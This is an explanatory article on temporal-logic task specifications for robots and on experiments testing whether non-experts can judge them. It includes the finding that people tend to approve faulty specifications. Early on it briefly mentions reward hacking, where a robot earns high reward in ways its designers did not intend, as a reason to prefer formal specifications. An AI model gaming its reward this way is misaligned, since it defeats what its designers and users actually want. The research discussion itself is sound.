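# Can Non-Experts Understand Formal Task Specifications for Robots?

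## What is a formal task specification, and what counts as understanding one?

A formal task specification defines which behaviours a robot may produce, using a logic with exact semantics. Two people can disagree about whether a robot obeyed the English instruction "Stay away from people and get to the charger soon". A formula for the same task has one meaning, and a computer can test a robot's behaviour against it. Researchers in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving facts about them, often also recommend such formulas on the grounds that people can read them. The symbols have fixed meanings, and the formulas are often short and can always be put into words.

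Two experiments have tested whether people can then tell what the robot may do. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested volunteers, most of whom had little or no background in formal methods. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) followed with a second experiment in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. Both teams used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to the older linear temporal logic (LTL).

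### Why roboticists write tasks in temporal logic

Reaching a point without a collision is easy to state, but real tasks have more requirements. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists several, such as visiting places in a set order, meeting deadlines, keeping safe distances and answering requests. In its running example, a robot patrolling an office floor has to survey every room periodically, recharge between rounds, carry dirty cups to the kitchen, keep off an epoxy floor and remain within range of the wifi router. Requirements like these concern whole sequences of states and the order of events, and temporal logic adds operators to ordinary logic to express them.

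The usual alternative in robot learning is a reward function, a numerical score that the learning algorithm maximises. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue that reward functions can lead to reward hacking, in which the robot gets a high score in a way its designers did not want, and that they are poorly suited to describing tasks with several parts or stages. A formula can state such a task compactly, and software can then either synthesise a controller that satisfies it or check an existing controller against it.

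Engineers do not have to write the formula by hand. Tumova and colleagues describe tools that accept structured English or drawings, language models that translate text into a formula, and algorithms that learn a formula from examples of good and bad behaviour. The person who has to approve a learned or translated formula may never have seen it before.

The approach comes from software. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) considered programs such as operating systems, which have no final output to check because they are not supposed to stop. He reduced their correctness to invariance, meaning that a property holds throughout every execution, and eventuality, meaning that whenever one situation arises, another will follow. His model of a system could also cover robot-driving programs, which he mentioned in passing, but all his examples were ordinary programs.

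### Always, eventually and until

LTL starts from atomic propositions, simple statements that are true or false at any given moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". It represents one complete run of the robot, its trajectory, as a sequence of steps, each with the set of propositions true at that step. Logicians call this sequence a trace. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒), and with temporal operators. STL keeps the temporal operators and attaches a time window to each.

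| Operator | LTL, at position i | STL, at time t |
|---|---|---|
| always | G φ: φ holds at i and at every later position | G[a,b] φ: φ holds at every time from t + a to t + b |
| eventually | F φ: φ holds at i or at some later position | F[a,b] φ: φ holds at some time from t + a to t + b |
| until | φ U ψ: ψ holds at some position j, which is i or later, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j | φ U[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some time s from t + a to t + b, and φ holds at every time from t up to but not including s |

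"Until" is the basic operator, and the other two follow from it. If σ is the sequence and "σ, i ⊨ φ" means that φ holds at position i of σ, then in LTL:

```
σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ   if and only if   there is a j ≥ i with σ, j ⊨ ψ,
                                and σ, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j

F φ  =  true U φ
G φ  =  ¬F ¬φ
```

The last line means that something always holds if its opposite never occurs. LTL also has a "next" operator, X, where X φ means that φ holds at the position immediately after the current one.

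The formal "until" differs a little from the English word. Someone who promises to wait until the bus comes has not promised that it will come, but φ U ψ is false if ψ never happens. The formula also places no condition on φ once ψ occurs.

Operators can also stand inside one another, and their order matters. G F φ means that φ keeps recurring for ever, which suits a patrol; F G φ means that from some point on φ holds permanently, which suits a robot that has to settle somewhere. Manganaris and colleagues give a typical combination for a robot in an office building:

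```
G F office1  ∧  G F office2  ∧  G (busy ⇒ ¬conference)  ∧  F breakroom
```

The robot must visit both offices again and again, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

That formula doesn't limit how long the robot may take. F breakroom is true even if the robot arrives next year. Pnueli noticed this gap but left it aside, because he considered whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds a separate kind of question. STL, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, uses time windows to set such limits. It also replaces true-or-false propositions with thresholds on measured quantities, such as "distance to the nearest obstacle is at least 0.5 metres". STL generally describes signals in continuous time, but in a game on a grid, time is the number of steps.

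Windows make nested formulas harder to read because each inner window is measured from the moment the outer operator picks out. G[0,10] F[0,5] (at charger) means that from every step between 0 and 10, the robot is at the charger within five steps, so a visit at step 15 can matter even though 15 does not appear in the formula. Hurley and colleagues simplified the formulas for their participants by using only G and F.

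### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, informally describe a safety property as one under which some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs. Under a liveness property, some good thing eventually does happen. They split a property into a safety part and a liveness part that together are equivalent to the original. Many robot tasks already come divided into things to avoid and things to achieve.

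*Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines a liveness property as a set L of infinite sequences such that every finite sequence σ has some infinite continuation ρ for which σ followed by ρ belongs to L. This means that a run can still satisfy the property whatever has happened so far. F(at goal) is a liveness property because a robot that has wandered for a thousand steps may still reach the goal. G(distance > 1) is not, because a single step too close to an obstacle violates it permanently.

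By the same test, F[0,30](at goal) is a safety property, because a run that passes step 30 without reaching the goal can no longer satisfy the formula. Missing the deadline is the bad thing that must not happen. Siu and colleagues and Hurley and colleagues use the terms more loosely, with safety meaning avoiding opponents and liveness meaning completing the task, whether or not there is a deadline. This looser usage is adequate for a game where the robot can lose only by failing to do one or the other, and it is the usage that applies to their experiments.

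### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, while validation is checking that the specification captures what people want. Hurley and colleagues take the distinction from an IEEE software engineering standard, under which validation means checking whether a product "solves the right problems". They add that usage varies between fields and that some people doubt the two are separate activities.

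This difference matters in practice for robots. Computers are good at verification. In model checking, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, a program explores every possible execution of a model of the system and either confirms that they all satisfy the formula or returns a counterexample. But a robot can pass this check and still do harm if the formula is wrong. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that nearly all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not from mistakes in implementing them.

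A computer could also do the validation only if someone first wrote down, completely and exactly, what people want, and that document would be another specification in need of validation. At some point a person has to compare a formula with what people want, so it would be valuable if people could read formulas.

Testing whether non-experts can understand a specification requires cases with a known right answer, so Hurley and colleagues used the rules of a game in place of a person's intentions. A program could easily check those rules, but participants had to act as if it could not, because real intentions such as "watch out for nearby cyclists" are much harder to write down.

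### A worked example

Their game has simple rules. The robot wins if it reaches the goal within 30 steps and is never within one square of an opponent, and the opponents do not move. A very small map is enough to show what can go wrong:

```
.  .  .  .  *        S   the robot's start
.  .  .  .  .        *   the goal
.  .  .  .  .        O   the opponent
.  .  .  .  x        x   within one square of the opponent
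S  .  .  x  O
```

At each step the robot moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Distance is measured in moves, so the goal is eight moves from the start. A run lasts 30 steps, and the rule about the opponent applies at every step, even after the robot reaches the goal. In the three specifications below, "distance" means distance to the opponent.

```
A    G[0,30](distance > 1)  ∧  F[0,30](at goal)
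B    G[0,10](distance > 1)  ∧  F[0,30](at goal)
C    G[0,30](distance > 1)  ∧  F[0,3](at goal)
```

Specification A is valid. Its left half is the rule about the opponent and its right half is the rule about the goal, so a run that satisfies both is a win.

Specification B looks almost the same, but its safety clause stops at step 10. Under B, the robot could stand in its corner for ten steps and then walk right along the bottom row. It would be next to the opponent at step 13 and on the opponent's square at step 14, then go straight up the right-hand side and reach the goal at step 18. This run satisfies B even though the robot loses, because the robot is far from the opponent throughout steps 0 to 10 and at the goal before step 30.

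Specification C is impossible to satisfy. The goal is eight steps away and the deadline is three.

C also shows why the definition of a valid specification needs care. If "valid" meant only that every trajectory satisfying the formula wins, C would pass, since there are no such trajectories and so none that loses. Siu and colleagues exclude this case by treating the absence of any plan as a separate way of being invalid, and they offered their participants three answers: valid, invalid because no plan can meet the specification, and invalid because the specification permits a loss. In symbols, with τ for a trajectory:

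```
φ is valid   if and only if   some τ satisfies φ,
                              and every τ that satisfies φ wins
```

Whether a formula is valid in this sense depends on the map. On a 20-by-20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, the goal would be 38 steps away, so A's 30-step deadline would make it as impossible to satisfy as C. A valid specification may also be stricter than the game requires. Shortening A's deadline to 20 steps on the original map would exclude some winning runs but allow no losing ones, so A would still be valid.

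STL can also measure the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula, called robustness. For an "always" clause, robustness is the smallest margin over the window. A robot that goes up the left side and along the top to the goal, then stays there, is never closer than four squares to the opponent, so its margin over the threshold of one is three. The losing run under B also scores three on B's safety clause, because the clause covers only the ten steps when the robot is still in its corner. Robustness measures agreement with the formula, so a faulty formula can produce a misleading score.

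A reader could meet specification A in any of three presentation formats. As a raw formula it is the line above. Siu and colleagues also tried English text, with each proposition on a line of its own and nested parts indented:

```
All of the following are true:
    At every step from 0 to 30:
        the distance to the opponent is greater than 1
    At some step from 0 to 30:
        the robot is at the goal
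```

Their remaining format was a decision tree with the propositions as its nodes, which resembles the output of some algorithms that learn STL formulas from data:

```
G[0,30](distance > 1) ?
├── no:   not allowed
└── yes:  F[0,30](at goal) ?
          ├── no:   not allowed
          └── yes:  allowed
```

All three define the same set of trajectories. Whether people do better with one than with another is a question for experiment.

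### Four abilities that pass for understanding

"Understanding" specification B can mean having any of four abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others.

The most basic kind of understanding is recognising the symbols, such as knowing that G means "always" and that the numbers after it are steps. People need this to read a raw formula, but it gives them little understanding beyond that. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier study of students in a class on specification and verification, who worked with Z, an older specification language. The students were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

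Another ability is checking whether a given trajectory satisfies a specification. To decide whether the losing run described above satisfies B, a reader goes through it step by step and finds the distance large enough up to step 10 and the robot at the goal at step 18, so the answer is yes. This takes patience and a firm grasp of the operators, but the procedure is fixed, and a small program called a runtime monitor can carry it out. Some earlier research on how people read LTL tested this ability.

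Predicting what the robot will do requires information that the formula does not contain. The small map has 70 eight-step routes from the start to the goal, and 62 of them avoid the opponent. Specification A permits all 62, provided the robot also avoids the opponent afterwards. It also permits an enormous number of slower runs. A reader can infer that the robot will have visited the goal by step 30, but its route depends on the planner or learned policy that picks one of the permitted runs.

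The last kind of understanding is the ability to judge all the trajectories that a specification allows, which validation requires. This is easy to confuse with prediction, and B shows the difference. Suppose the robot's planner always takes a shortest permitted route and then parks at the goal. Someone who knows this will correctly predict that the robot will win under B, because every such route ends by step 8, while the safety clause still applies. B is still invalid, because nothing in it keeps the robot away from the opponent after the clause stops applying. The robot could still be moving then if an engineer installed a different planner or a flat battery delayed it by ten steps.

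Judging them all is also the hardest of the four, partly because there are too many runs to check. Even this tiny map allows more than ten billion billion different runs of 30 steps. The evidence is also lopsided. All 62 safe direct routes satisfy B and win if the robot then stays put, but a reader who traced every one would be no nearer to proving B valid. The single run in which the robot dawdles for ten steps is enough to prove B invalid. Hurley and colleagues built this asymmetry into part of their experiment by requiring participants to produce three winning trajectories before calling a specification valid, but only one losing trajectory before calling it invalid. They note that three trajectories are not an exhaustive search.

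To establish that a specification is valid, a reader needs one argument that covers every run. For A the argument is short, because its two clauses match the two rules of the game. Longer formulas with nested windows seldom correspond so directly to what people want. A reader who suspects a fault needs instead to look for the worst run that the formula permits. Neither task comes naturally to someone who pictures the robot doing its task properly and checks that the formula allows it. Siu and colleagues suspect that some of their participants did something like this and stopped once they had found one winning plan.

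The framework in Sanneman and Shah's (2022) *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* helps classify these abilities. It builds on research on pilots and other operators of complex machines, which divides awareness of a situation into perception, comprehension and projection. For an AI system, perception is knowing what the system did or is doing. Comprehension is knowing why, in terms of its goals, rules and constraints. Projection, or prediction, is knowing what it will do next, or would do if circumstances changed.

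A trajectory is information for perception. A specification is a list of constraints, so it belongs with comprehension, and checking a trajectory against it connects perception and comprehension. Predicting the robot's behaviour is projection by definition. Judging every permitted trajectory is also projection, in one of its more demanding forms. Sanneman and Shah divide projection into forward simulation, which is working out what follows from a given change, and backward reasoning, which is working out what would bring about a given outcome. Finding the fault in B is backward reasoning from a loss. Hurley and colleagues, who use this framework, accept that validation is unusually demanding because people have to account for every consequence of the robot's policy.

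Sanneman and Shah also warn that explanations at the level of comprehension may not enable people to make all the predictions they need. They were referring to explanations of single decisions, which may reveal only part of a system's rules. A formal specification gives all the constraints, but the reader of B still has to imagine the slow walk along the bottom row. Their levels concern the content of an explanation, not its form, so the formula, the English text and the tree are all at the same level. A clearer layout may make the symbols easier to read, but the reader must still do the simulation mentally.

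## What do claims of interpretability assert, and how often have they been tested?

The claim that a formal task specification is "interpretable" can mean that it has exact semantics, that a machine can check a robot against it, that people trained in formal methods can read it, or that lay users, who have no such training, can judge the robot by it. Researchers can settle the first two claims with logic and software, but they need to test the last two with people.

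Specification B from the worked example shows that some of these claims can hold when others don't. A program can check any run against it, and an engineer who knows STL could read it aloud correctly, but a lay user could approve it without noticing that its safety clause stops applying too early.

In Siu and colleagues' reading of the literature, researchers call a specification interpretable when most or all of its numbers refer to something. Sometimes they also require that it not be too large or complex, though nobody states the limit. These criteria concern semantics and length, but researchers often use the term to imply that people will understand the specification.

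"Predictability" is ambiguous in the same way. Manganaris and colleagues write that formal approaches address robots' predictability by giving guarantees about their behaviour over long periods. Such a guarantee covers every run, but a person cannot tell from it which of the permitted runs will happen.

### What authors offer in support

The algorithm in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) finds the smallest LTL formula that separates example runs showing a behaviour from runs that do not. Camacho and McIlraith are unusually open in calling it "a premise" of their work that LTL is more interpretable than automata or other formal languages. In support, they mention that non-experts widely use LTL to specify what they want from software, and that formulas resemble English once "always" replaces G, as in "Always have-key". They give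 no evidence of how well those non-experts understood what they wrote, and their English examples have only one operator each.

They also compare formulas with automata, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows that a run follows step by step. In their tests, formulas as short as p U q corresponded to automata with three or four states and 24 to 32 arrows, which they consider too many arrows for a person to interpret easily. The number is high largely because they count a separate arrow out of each state for each of the eight combinations of true and false that three propositions allow. Someone drawing the automaton for p U q by hand would need only five arrows, labeled with conditions such as "p and not q".

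Another of their results shows a risk in short formulas. They generated runs of an agent that ships five orders, always in the same sequence, and had the algorithm distinguish this agent from others that used different sequences. One formula with a perfect score means roughly that order 5 stays unshipped until four stacks are available. Camacho and McIlraith point out that formulas like this pick out a side effect that happens to set the agent apart, rather than describing its behaviour. A reader could understand the whole formula and still not know the sequence in which the agent ships its orders.

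Resemblance to English is also the main argument in Li, Serlin and colleagues' (2019) *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*. They had two robots learn to cook and serve hot dogs, with rewards that software derived from a temporal logic formula. The logic was a relative of LTL for runs of finite length. For them, an interpretable reward is one that people easily understand and know how to improve, and they call their language easily interpretable because it is "very similar to plain English". One of its operators is even called "then":

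```
φ1 T φ2  =  φ1 ∧ X F φ2
```

The formula means that φ1 holds now and φ2 holds at some later step. In English, "turn on the grill, then put the sausage on it" suggests that the sausage stays off the grill until the grill is on. But the operator by itself also allows a robot to put the sausage on the cold grill, take it off, turn on the grill and put the sausage back. An English-sounding operator can therefore mislead a reader who assumes it means the same as the English word.

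In their experiments, Li and colleagues ran each trained policy 30 times, counted how often it completed the task, and tracked whether the robots stayed safe during training. The results support the claim that software can turn a formula into working behaviour, but they don't show whether a user would read the formula correctly. The automaton that produces the cooking robot's rewards has 22 nodes and 43 edges. Li and colleagues consider this size manageable but warn that automata can grow rapidly as formulas become more complex.

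*Interpretable Policies from Formally-Specified Temporal Properties* (DeCastro, Leung and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for engineers who test self-driving cars against simulated drivers. A simulated driver's style depends on numerical settings whose effects are hard to foresee. The method converts these into new settings that vary with how strongly the driving satisfies an STL formula, so the engineer can choose an easy driver or a difficult one. DeCastro and colleagues "posit" that the formula itself is human-interpretable.

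They also define an "interpretability metric", with ρ as the formula's robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies it:

```
m = tanh(ρ)
```

This maps the margin to a range from −1 to 1. The metric is useful for arranging the settings, but it doesn't use readers' answers. On specification B's safety clause, the losing run and the winning run from the worked example would both score about 0.995.

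### The case for formulas

There are good reasons to expect a formula to be easier to understand than the alternatives. A reader of "distance > 1" can say what the distance is and what the 1 is for. A neural network has a very large number of parameters, and as Siu and colleagues acknowledge, no one can say what most of them mean.

Formulas can also be very short without being less accurate. In the shipping task, most of the formulas that Camacho and McIlraith learned had only three symbols, counting operators and propositions. These formulas classified behaviour about as well as a neural network, which reached 99.8% accuracy when it had ten examples of each behaviour.

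Formulas are also easier to correct. Li and colleagues point out that when a robot learns its reward from demonstrations, people cannot make sense of the resulting parameters and so find the reward hard to improve. Someone who finds a fault in a formula can rewrite the clause responsible. Dividing the task into named stages let Li and colleagues see that their own robot was slow to learn to turn on the grill, which they could explain by the fact that it received a reward only once the switch flipped. They had designed the system, however, so this example doesn't show whether non-experts could do the same.

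All this makes it plausible that formulas are easier to understand than networks or learned rewards. They could be much easier and still be too hard for a lay user to judge a robot by. Siu and colleagues reproduce a formula that Aasi and colleagues' software learned from data, and describe it as a simple case:

```
φ  = (φ1 ∧ φ2) ∨ (¬φ1 ∧ φ3)
φ1 = G[470,491](z < 1.69)
φ2 = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31)
φ3 = F[473,491](y < 10.54)
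```

The formula is short, and every symbol refers to a measured quantity or a time. In words, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v_y must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490; otherwise y must drop below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. Even with this translation, a reader would need to know a good deal about the system to say whether this behaviour is desirable.

Siu and colleagues add that researchers usually write the English versions of the formulas in their papers by hand. If a reader finds the English clear, that shows the researchers can explain their formula, but a user who receives only the software's output will not have that explanation.

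### Claims made since the first experiment

In 2023, Siu and colleagues recommended that the formal methods community stop claiming that formal semantics are inherently interpretable to people, but similar claims have continued to appear. *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning* (Lequen, 2024) describes an algorithm that learns temporal logic formulas from examples of an agent solving small planning problems. Lequen calls the formulas "human-readable" and says they partly describe the agent's policy.

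In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) write for regulators who must assess a robot without seeing its internal workings. People state safety rules in ordinary language, and the rules are then translated into STL formulas. Software measures how well recorded runs satisfy the formulas, and the regulator uses the scores to tell the designer what to improve. Across six specifications, in a racing game and on a small wheeled robot, the rate at which the specifications were satisfied rose by 43.8% on average after retraining.

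That result is good evidence that a machine can check robots against STL and that the scores help designers. Sakano and colleagues call the safety rules "human-readable", which is easy to accept for the ordinary-language versions. But a regulator who relies on the scores also needs to know that each formula means the same as the rule it came from, and the contributions they list don't include a test of whether regulators can tell whether it does.

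Researchers also use the idea to describe whole research programmes. A web page from the University of Illinois, *Explainable and Verifiable Learning* (2026), presents temporal logic as part of an effort to create agents that are "explainable-by-design". The page summarises research interests and reports no experiments. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found papers arguing that a system explainable by design needs no human experiments. They reply that giving an explanation, like sending a signal, does not show that anyone received it correctly.

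### How many papers tested the claim?

Before running their experiment, Siu and colleagues checked how often researchers had tested the interpretability of temporal logic on people. They searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 with this query:

```
(interpretable OR explainable OR transparency) "temporal logic"
```

The search returned 38 papers. The researchers judged 25 to be on topic, meaning that the papers' authors either claimed people could interpret formal specifications or used specifications inside an automated process to make it more interpretable. The researchers then scored each paper on two criteria adapted from an earlier survey by Miller and colleagues.

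One criterion was the use of social science. A paper scored 1 if it cited research showing that its way of improving interpretability suits people, and 2 if its algorithm also used the method from that research. Of the 25 papers, 22 scored 0, three scored 1 and none scored 2. The other criterion was whether anyone besides the authors had tried to interpret the specifications a paper's method produced, and no paper met it.

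The sample is small. If the 25 papers were a random draw from a larger literature, finding no tests among them would still be compatible with a true testing rate of up to about 11%. The query also has no term for "human-readable" or "understandable", so it may have missed relevant papers. The result covers only papers that propose methods. Other researchers had already studied how people read formal specifications, but all the participants in the studies that Siu and colleagues found had some training in formal methods, which left no evidence for the claim about lay users.

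Suh and colleagues asked a similar question about explainable AI in general. Their team overlaps with the earlier ones, as it includes Siu and also Hurley, who led the second STL experiment. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining their searches of Scopus, another database of research. The search for explainable AI returned 18,254 papers. Adding terms that suggest human evaluation cut this to 253, which the team read. They set aside 16 as off topic and found some form of human study in 128 of the remaining 237. Their paper's title is based on the share of the original 18,254 papers that these 128 represent, which is 0.7%. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the team's employer, that they had expected 30 or 40%.

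The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and the second filter required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but did not include "study" or "participant". An abstract that mentions "a user study with 40 participants" would fail the filter, and Suh and colleagues would count the paper as untested. They did not read the 18,001 papers that the filter removed. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, used both "user study" and "participant" as search terms.

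Other reviews have found many more human studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counts 220 papers with user studies between January 2012 and July 2022. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues analysed 607 in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025). If all 607 belonged among the 18,254 papers, the share would be 3.3%. Suh and colleagues anticipated an undercount and observed that even a tenfold one would raise the rate only to 7%.

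The denominator has the opposite fault, because it includes papers that need no human study. The search picked up any paper with a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "transparent machine learning" in its title or abstract, even if its authors never claimed that people would understand a particular system, so it would include an essay on the law of transparent AI. Suh and colleagues concede that researchers who use explanations to make scientific discoveries may not need a user study, since experts in the field can check the discovery directly, but they believe such papers are a small minority.

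They also removed off-topic papers from the total at the rate found among the 253, which left the result at about 0.7%. That correction assumes that the unread papers were off topic no more often than papers selected for mentioning human evaluation, which seems unlikely. Among the 237 on-topic papers that mentioned human evaluation, 54% had a human study. The rate among all papers that claim to help people understand AI must lie between about 0.7% and 54%, but this search cannot show where.

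The rate is higher when only papers mainly about explainability are counted. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, examined 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to select papers mainly about explainability and answer 20 questions about each. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included user studies and 77% introduced new methods. When the team answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, their answers matched the model's on 22 (88%). Because this small check was spread over 20 different questions, it is weak evidence of how accurately the model identified user studies. The team also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

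Earlier surveys, which Suh and colleagues summarise, vary even more. Miller and colleagues found no human testing in 23 workshop papers. Nauta and colleagues found it in a fifth of 300 conference papers, and Wells and Bednarz found it in eight of 25 papers on reinforcement learning. Much of the variation probably comes from which papers each team chose to count. In each of these samples, though, most authors who offered explanations had not tested them on people. Only the audit by Siu and colleagues concerned temporal logic specifically, and its search ended in 2022.

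### How good are the tests that exist?

A user study can also be too weak to support the claim it accompanies. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the studies in their 607 papers lacked such things as reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, and a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation, and that they poorly reflected real users and applications. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no useful information. Without that comparison, researchers cannot tell whether people benefited from the information in an explanation or only felt reassured by receiving it.

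Suh and colleagues noticed similar problems in the 128 papers they counted as including a human study. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many used students in place of the intended users. In many papers, the researchers only asked people whether they found the system explainable, or had them choose between the proposed explanation and an obviously worse one.

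Questions like these would be an especially weak test of whether someone understands a formal task specification. Someone could sincerely call specification B clear because it is short and each part is easy to put into words. To learn whether they understand what B permits, an experimenter would have to ask them whether a robot that obeys it can still lose the game.

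## Can people tell from a specification whether a robot will always succeed?

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults this question, which MIT News (2023) worded as "If the robot follows these rules exactly, does it always win?" Participants answered correctly less than half the time. They did much better on valid specifications than on those under which the robot could lose.

### Participants, training and the game

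Siu and colleagues recruited from the volunteer pool of the MIT Behavioral Research Lab, which includes members of the general public. To include some experts, they also emailed formal methods research groups other than their own. In the final sample, 49 people had a rating below four out of five for familiarity with formal methods, and 13 had a rating of four or more. The researchers had lowered some self-ratings after reading participants' explanations, because a few people had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic.

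Everyone received $5 for finishing and $0.67 for each correct answer. The person with the most correct answers got another $25, so nobody could earn more than $50.

Before the test, participants, including those who had never seen temporal logic, learned the rules of the game, the STL notation and how to read a decision tree. They then answered practice questions on the game and on specifications in each of the three presentation formats, and got feedback after every question.

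The game was capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it back to its home region while avoiding any red opponents. Only some maps had opponents, and they never moved. The return trip makes this game slightly more complicated than the one in the worked example, where the robot only has to reach a goal. A designer could express the round trip by putting one operator inside another:

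```
F[0,15](at flag  ∧  F[0,15](at home))
```

This illustrative formula means that the robot is at the flag by step 15 and is home no more than 15 steps after that.

Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case consisted of a starting map and a specification for the blue team's plans. The specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols, and Siu told MIT News that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". For each case, participants chose one of three answers: valid (like specification A in the worked example), invalid because no plan exists (like C), or invalid because blue can lose (like B). They also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident".

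Siu and colleagues expected people to do better if they had more education or knew more about formal methods, and if the specification was simpler or came in some form other than a raw formula. They also examined whether a specification's actual validity affected how well people did. They had made no prediction about this, but it had a large effect.

### Overall accuracy and two baselines

Participants averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30 (45%), with a standard deviation of 6.1 (20 percentage points). For comparison, the two strategies below show what someone could score without reading the specifications. Their scores are calculated from the fact that half of the specifications were valid, not measured in the experiment.

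| | Correct out of 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among the three answers at random | 10 | 33% |
| Average participant | 13.6 | 45% |
| Answering "valid" every time | about 15 | about 50% |

The average participant did better than random choice and slightly worse than someone who approved everything without reading it. With 62 participants, the average has a margin of error of about 1.5 questions in either direction. That is small enough to rule out random choice, but not quite small enough to rule out a true average of 15, the score for approving everything. So the experiment doesn't establish that people do worse than they would by approving everything, but it gives almost no evidence that they do better.

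Guessers can also favour one answer. Suppose someone ignores the specification, answers "valid" with probability v, and divides the remaining answers evenly between the two kinds of "invalid":

```
expected accuracy  =  ½ · v  +  ½ · (1 − v)/2  =  (1 + v)/4
```

At v = 0.8 this comes to 45%, so a person who approved four out of five specifications without looking at them would match the average participant. The average alone is therefore poor evidence that people learned anything from the specifications.

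The spread of scores is better evidence that some participants understood the specifications. If everyone had the same 45% chance of answering each question correctly, luck would produce a standard deviation of about 2.7 questions, less than half the actual spread. A score one standard deviation above the average is nearly 20 out of 30. No guessing strategy has an expected score above 15, so people who scored that high probably understood a good deal. Familiarity with formal methods explains a little of this variation, so the average for lay users alone was probably somewhat below 45%.

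### Accuracy on valid and invalid specifications

Siu and colleagues found that participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications (p = 0.001, d = 0.82), but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose (p < 0.0001, d = −1.12). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, here of right and wrong answers, divided by a standard deviation. Both differences are large by the usual convention, which counts anything beyond 0.8 in either direction as large.

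Random guessing among three answers would be wrong two-thirds of the time, so participants' mostly wrong answers about the invalid specifications don't by themselves show that anything misled them. But guessing would also have made them mostly wrong about the valid specifications, and they were mostly right about those. Since their overall accuracy was 45% and half the cases were valid, their accuracy on the invalid half must have been below about 40%. The effect of validity was also significant (p < 0.001) in a regression that accounted for age, education, familiarity with formal methods, presentation format and complexity.

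Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is. The counts of right and wrong answers don't quite establish this bias, because someone who answered "no plan" about specification B would be wrong without having approved anything. But people who often gave that answer would also have given it about valid specifications and done badly on those, so too much approval is the simpler explanation.

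The bias matters because someone who approves B may send a robot into a collision, whereas rejecting a valid specification wastes an engineer's time.

There is some evidence of the same tendency in data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), which studied how students and researchers misunderstand LTL. In one task, people decided whether a single run satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that these participants did better than those in their own study. This is unsurprising, since they knew some LTL, had only two answers to choose from and needed to consider only one run. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one, which concerned runs that did not satisfy the formula. People apparently found it harder to notice a mismatch than to confirm a match, even when they had been studying logic.

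A more recent experiment on software is closer to the task of judging every permitted run. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if some condition is false. The programmers had to decide whether the assertion correctly described the function's behaviour. An assertion was incorrect if it would raise an error on even one correct result, so a single counterexample was enough to reject it, as it is for B. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than tossing a coin.

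The bad assertions were too strict, because they rejected correct results, whereas B is too lax. The assertions were also in Python and had nothing to do with robots. But all of these participants could read the notation and still had trouble with the faulty cases, which suggests that the difficulty is not limited to temporal logic or to beginners.

Their results also varied widely from one function to the next. For a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, 92% of programmers recognised the correct assertion and 10% caught the incorrect one. For a function that checks whether parentheses match, the figures were 18% and 82%. An average bias can therefore depend heavily on which cases the researchers include. Siu and colleagues used 60 cases, and their regression had terms for length and nesting but none for individual specifications, so a few especially misleading specifications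 could account for part of the effect.

Another reason for caution is that Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of validity on correctness in their follow-up, which allowed only two answers. They had roughly a quarter as many judgements to analyse, so they could have missed a moderate effect, but an effect as large as the one from 2023 should have been easier to detect.

### Why people may approve faulty specifications

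Siu and colleagues suggest several causes. One draws on research by the psychologist P. C. Wason in 1959. People take longer to process negative information than positive, and they tend to avoid mental effort. Answering "invalid" takes more effort than answering "valid" because the reader also has to work out what goes wrong and, in this experiment, choose between two ways of going wrong.

They also mention status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are. An operator who has used a specification for months may well be reluctant to reject it. But this seems a weaker explanation of the experiment's results, because participants had never seen the specifications before and their answers didn't affect any robot's behavior.

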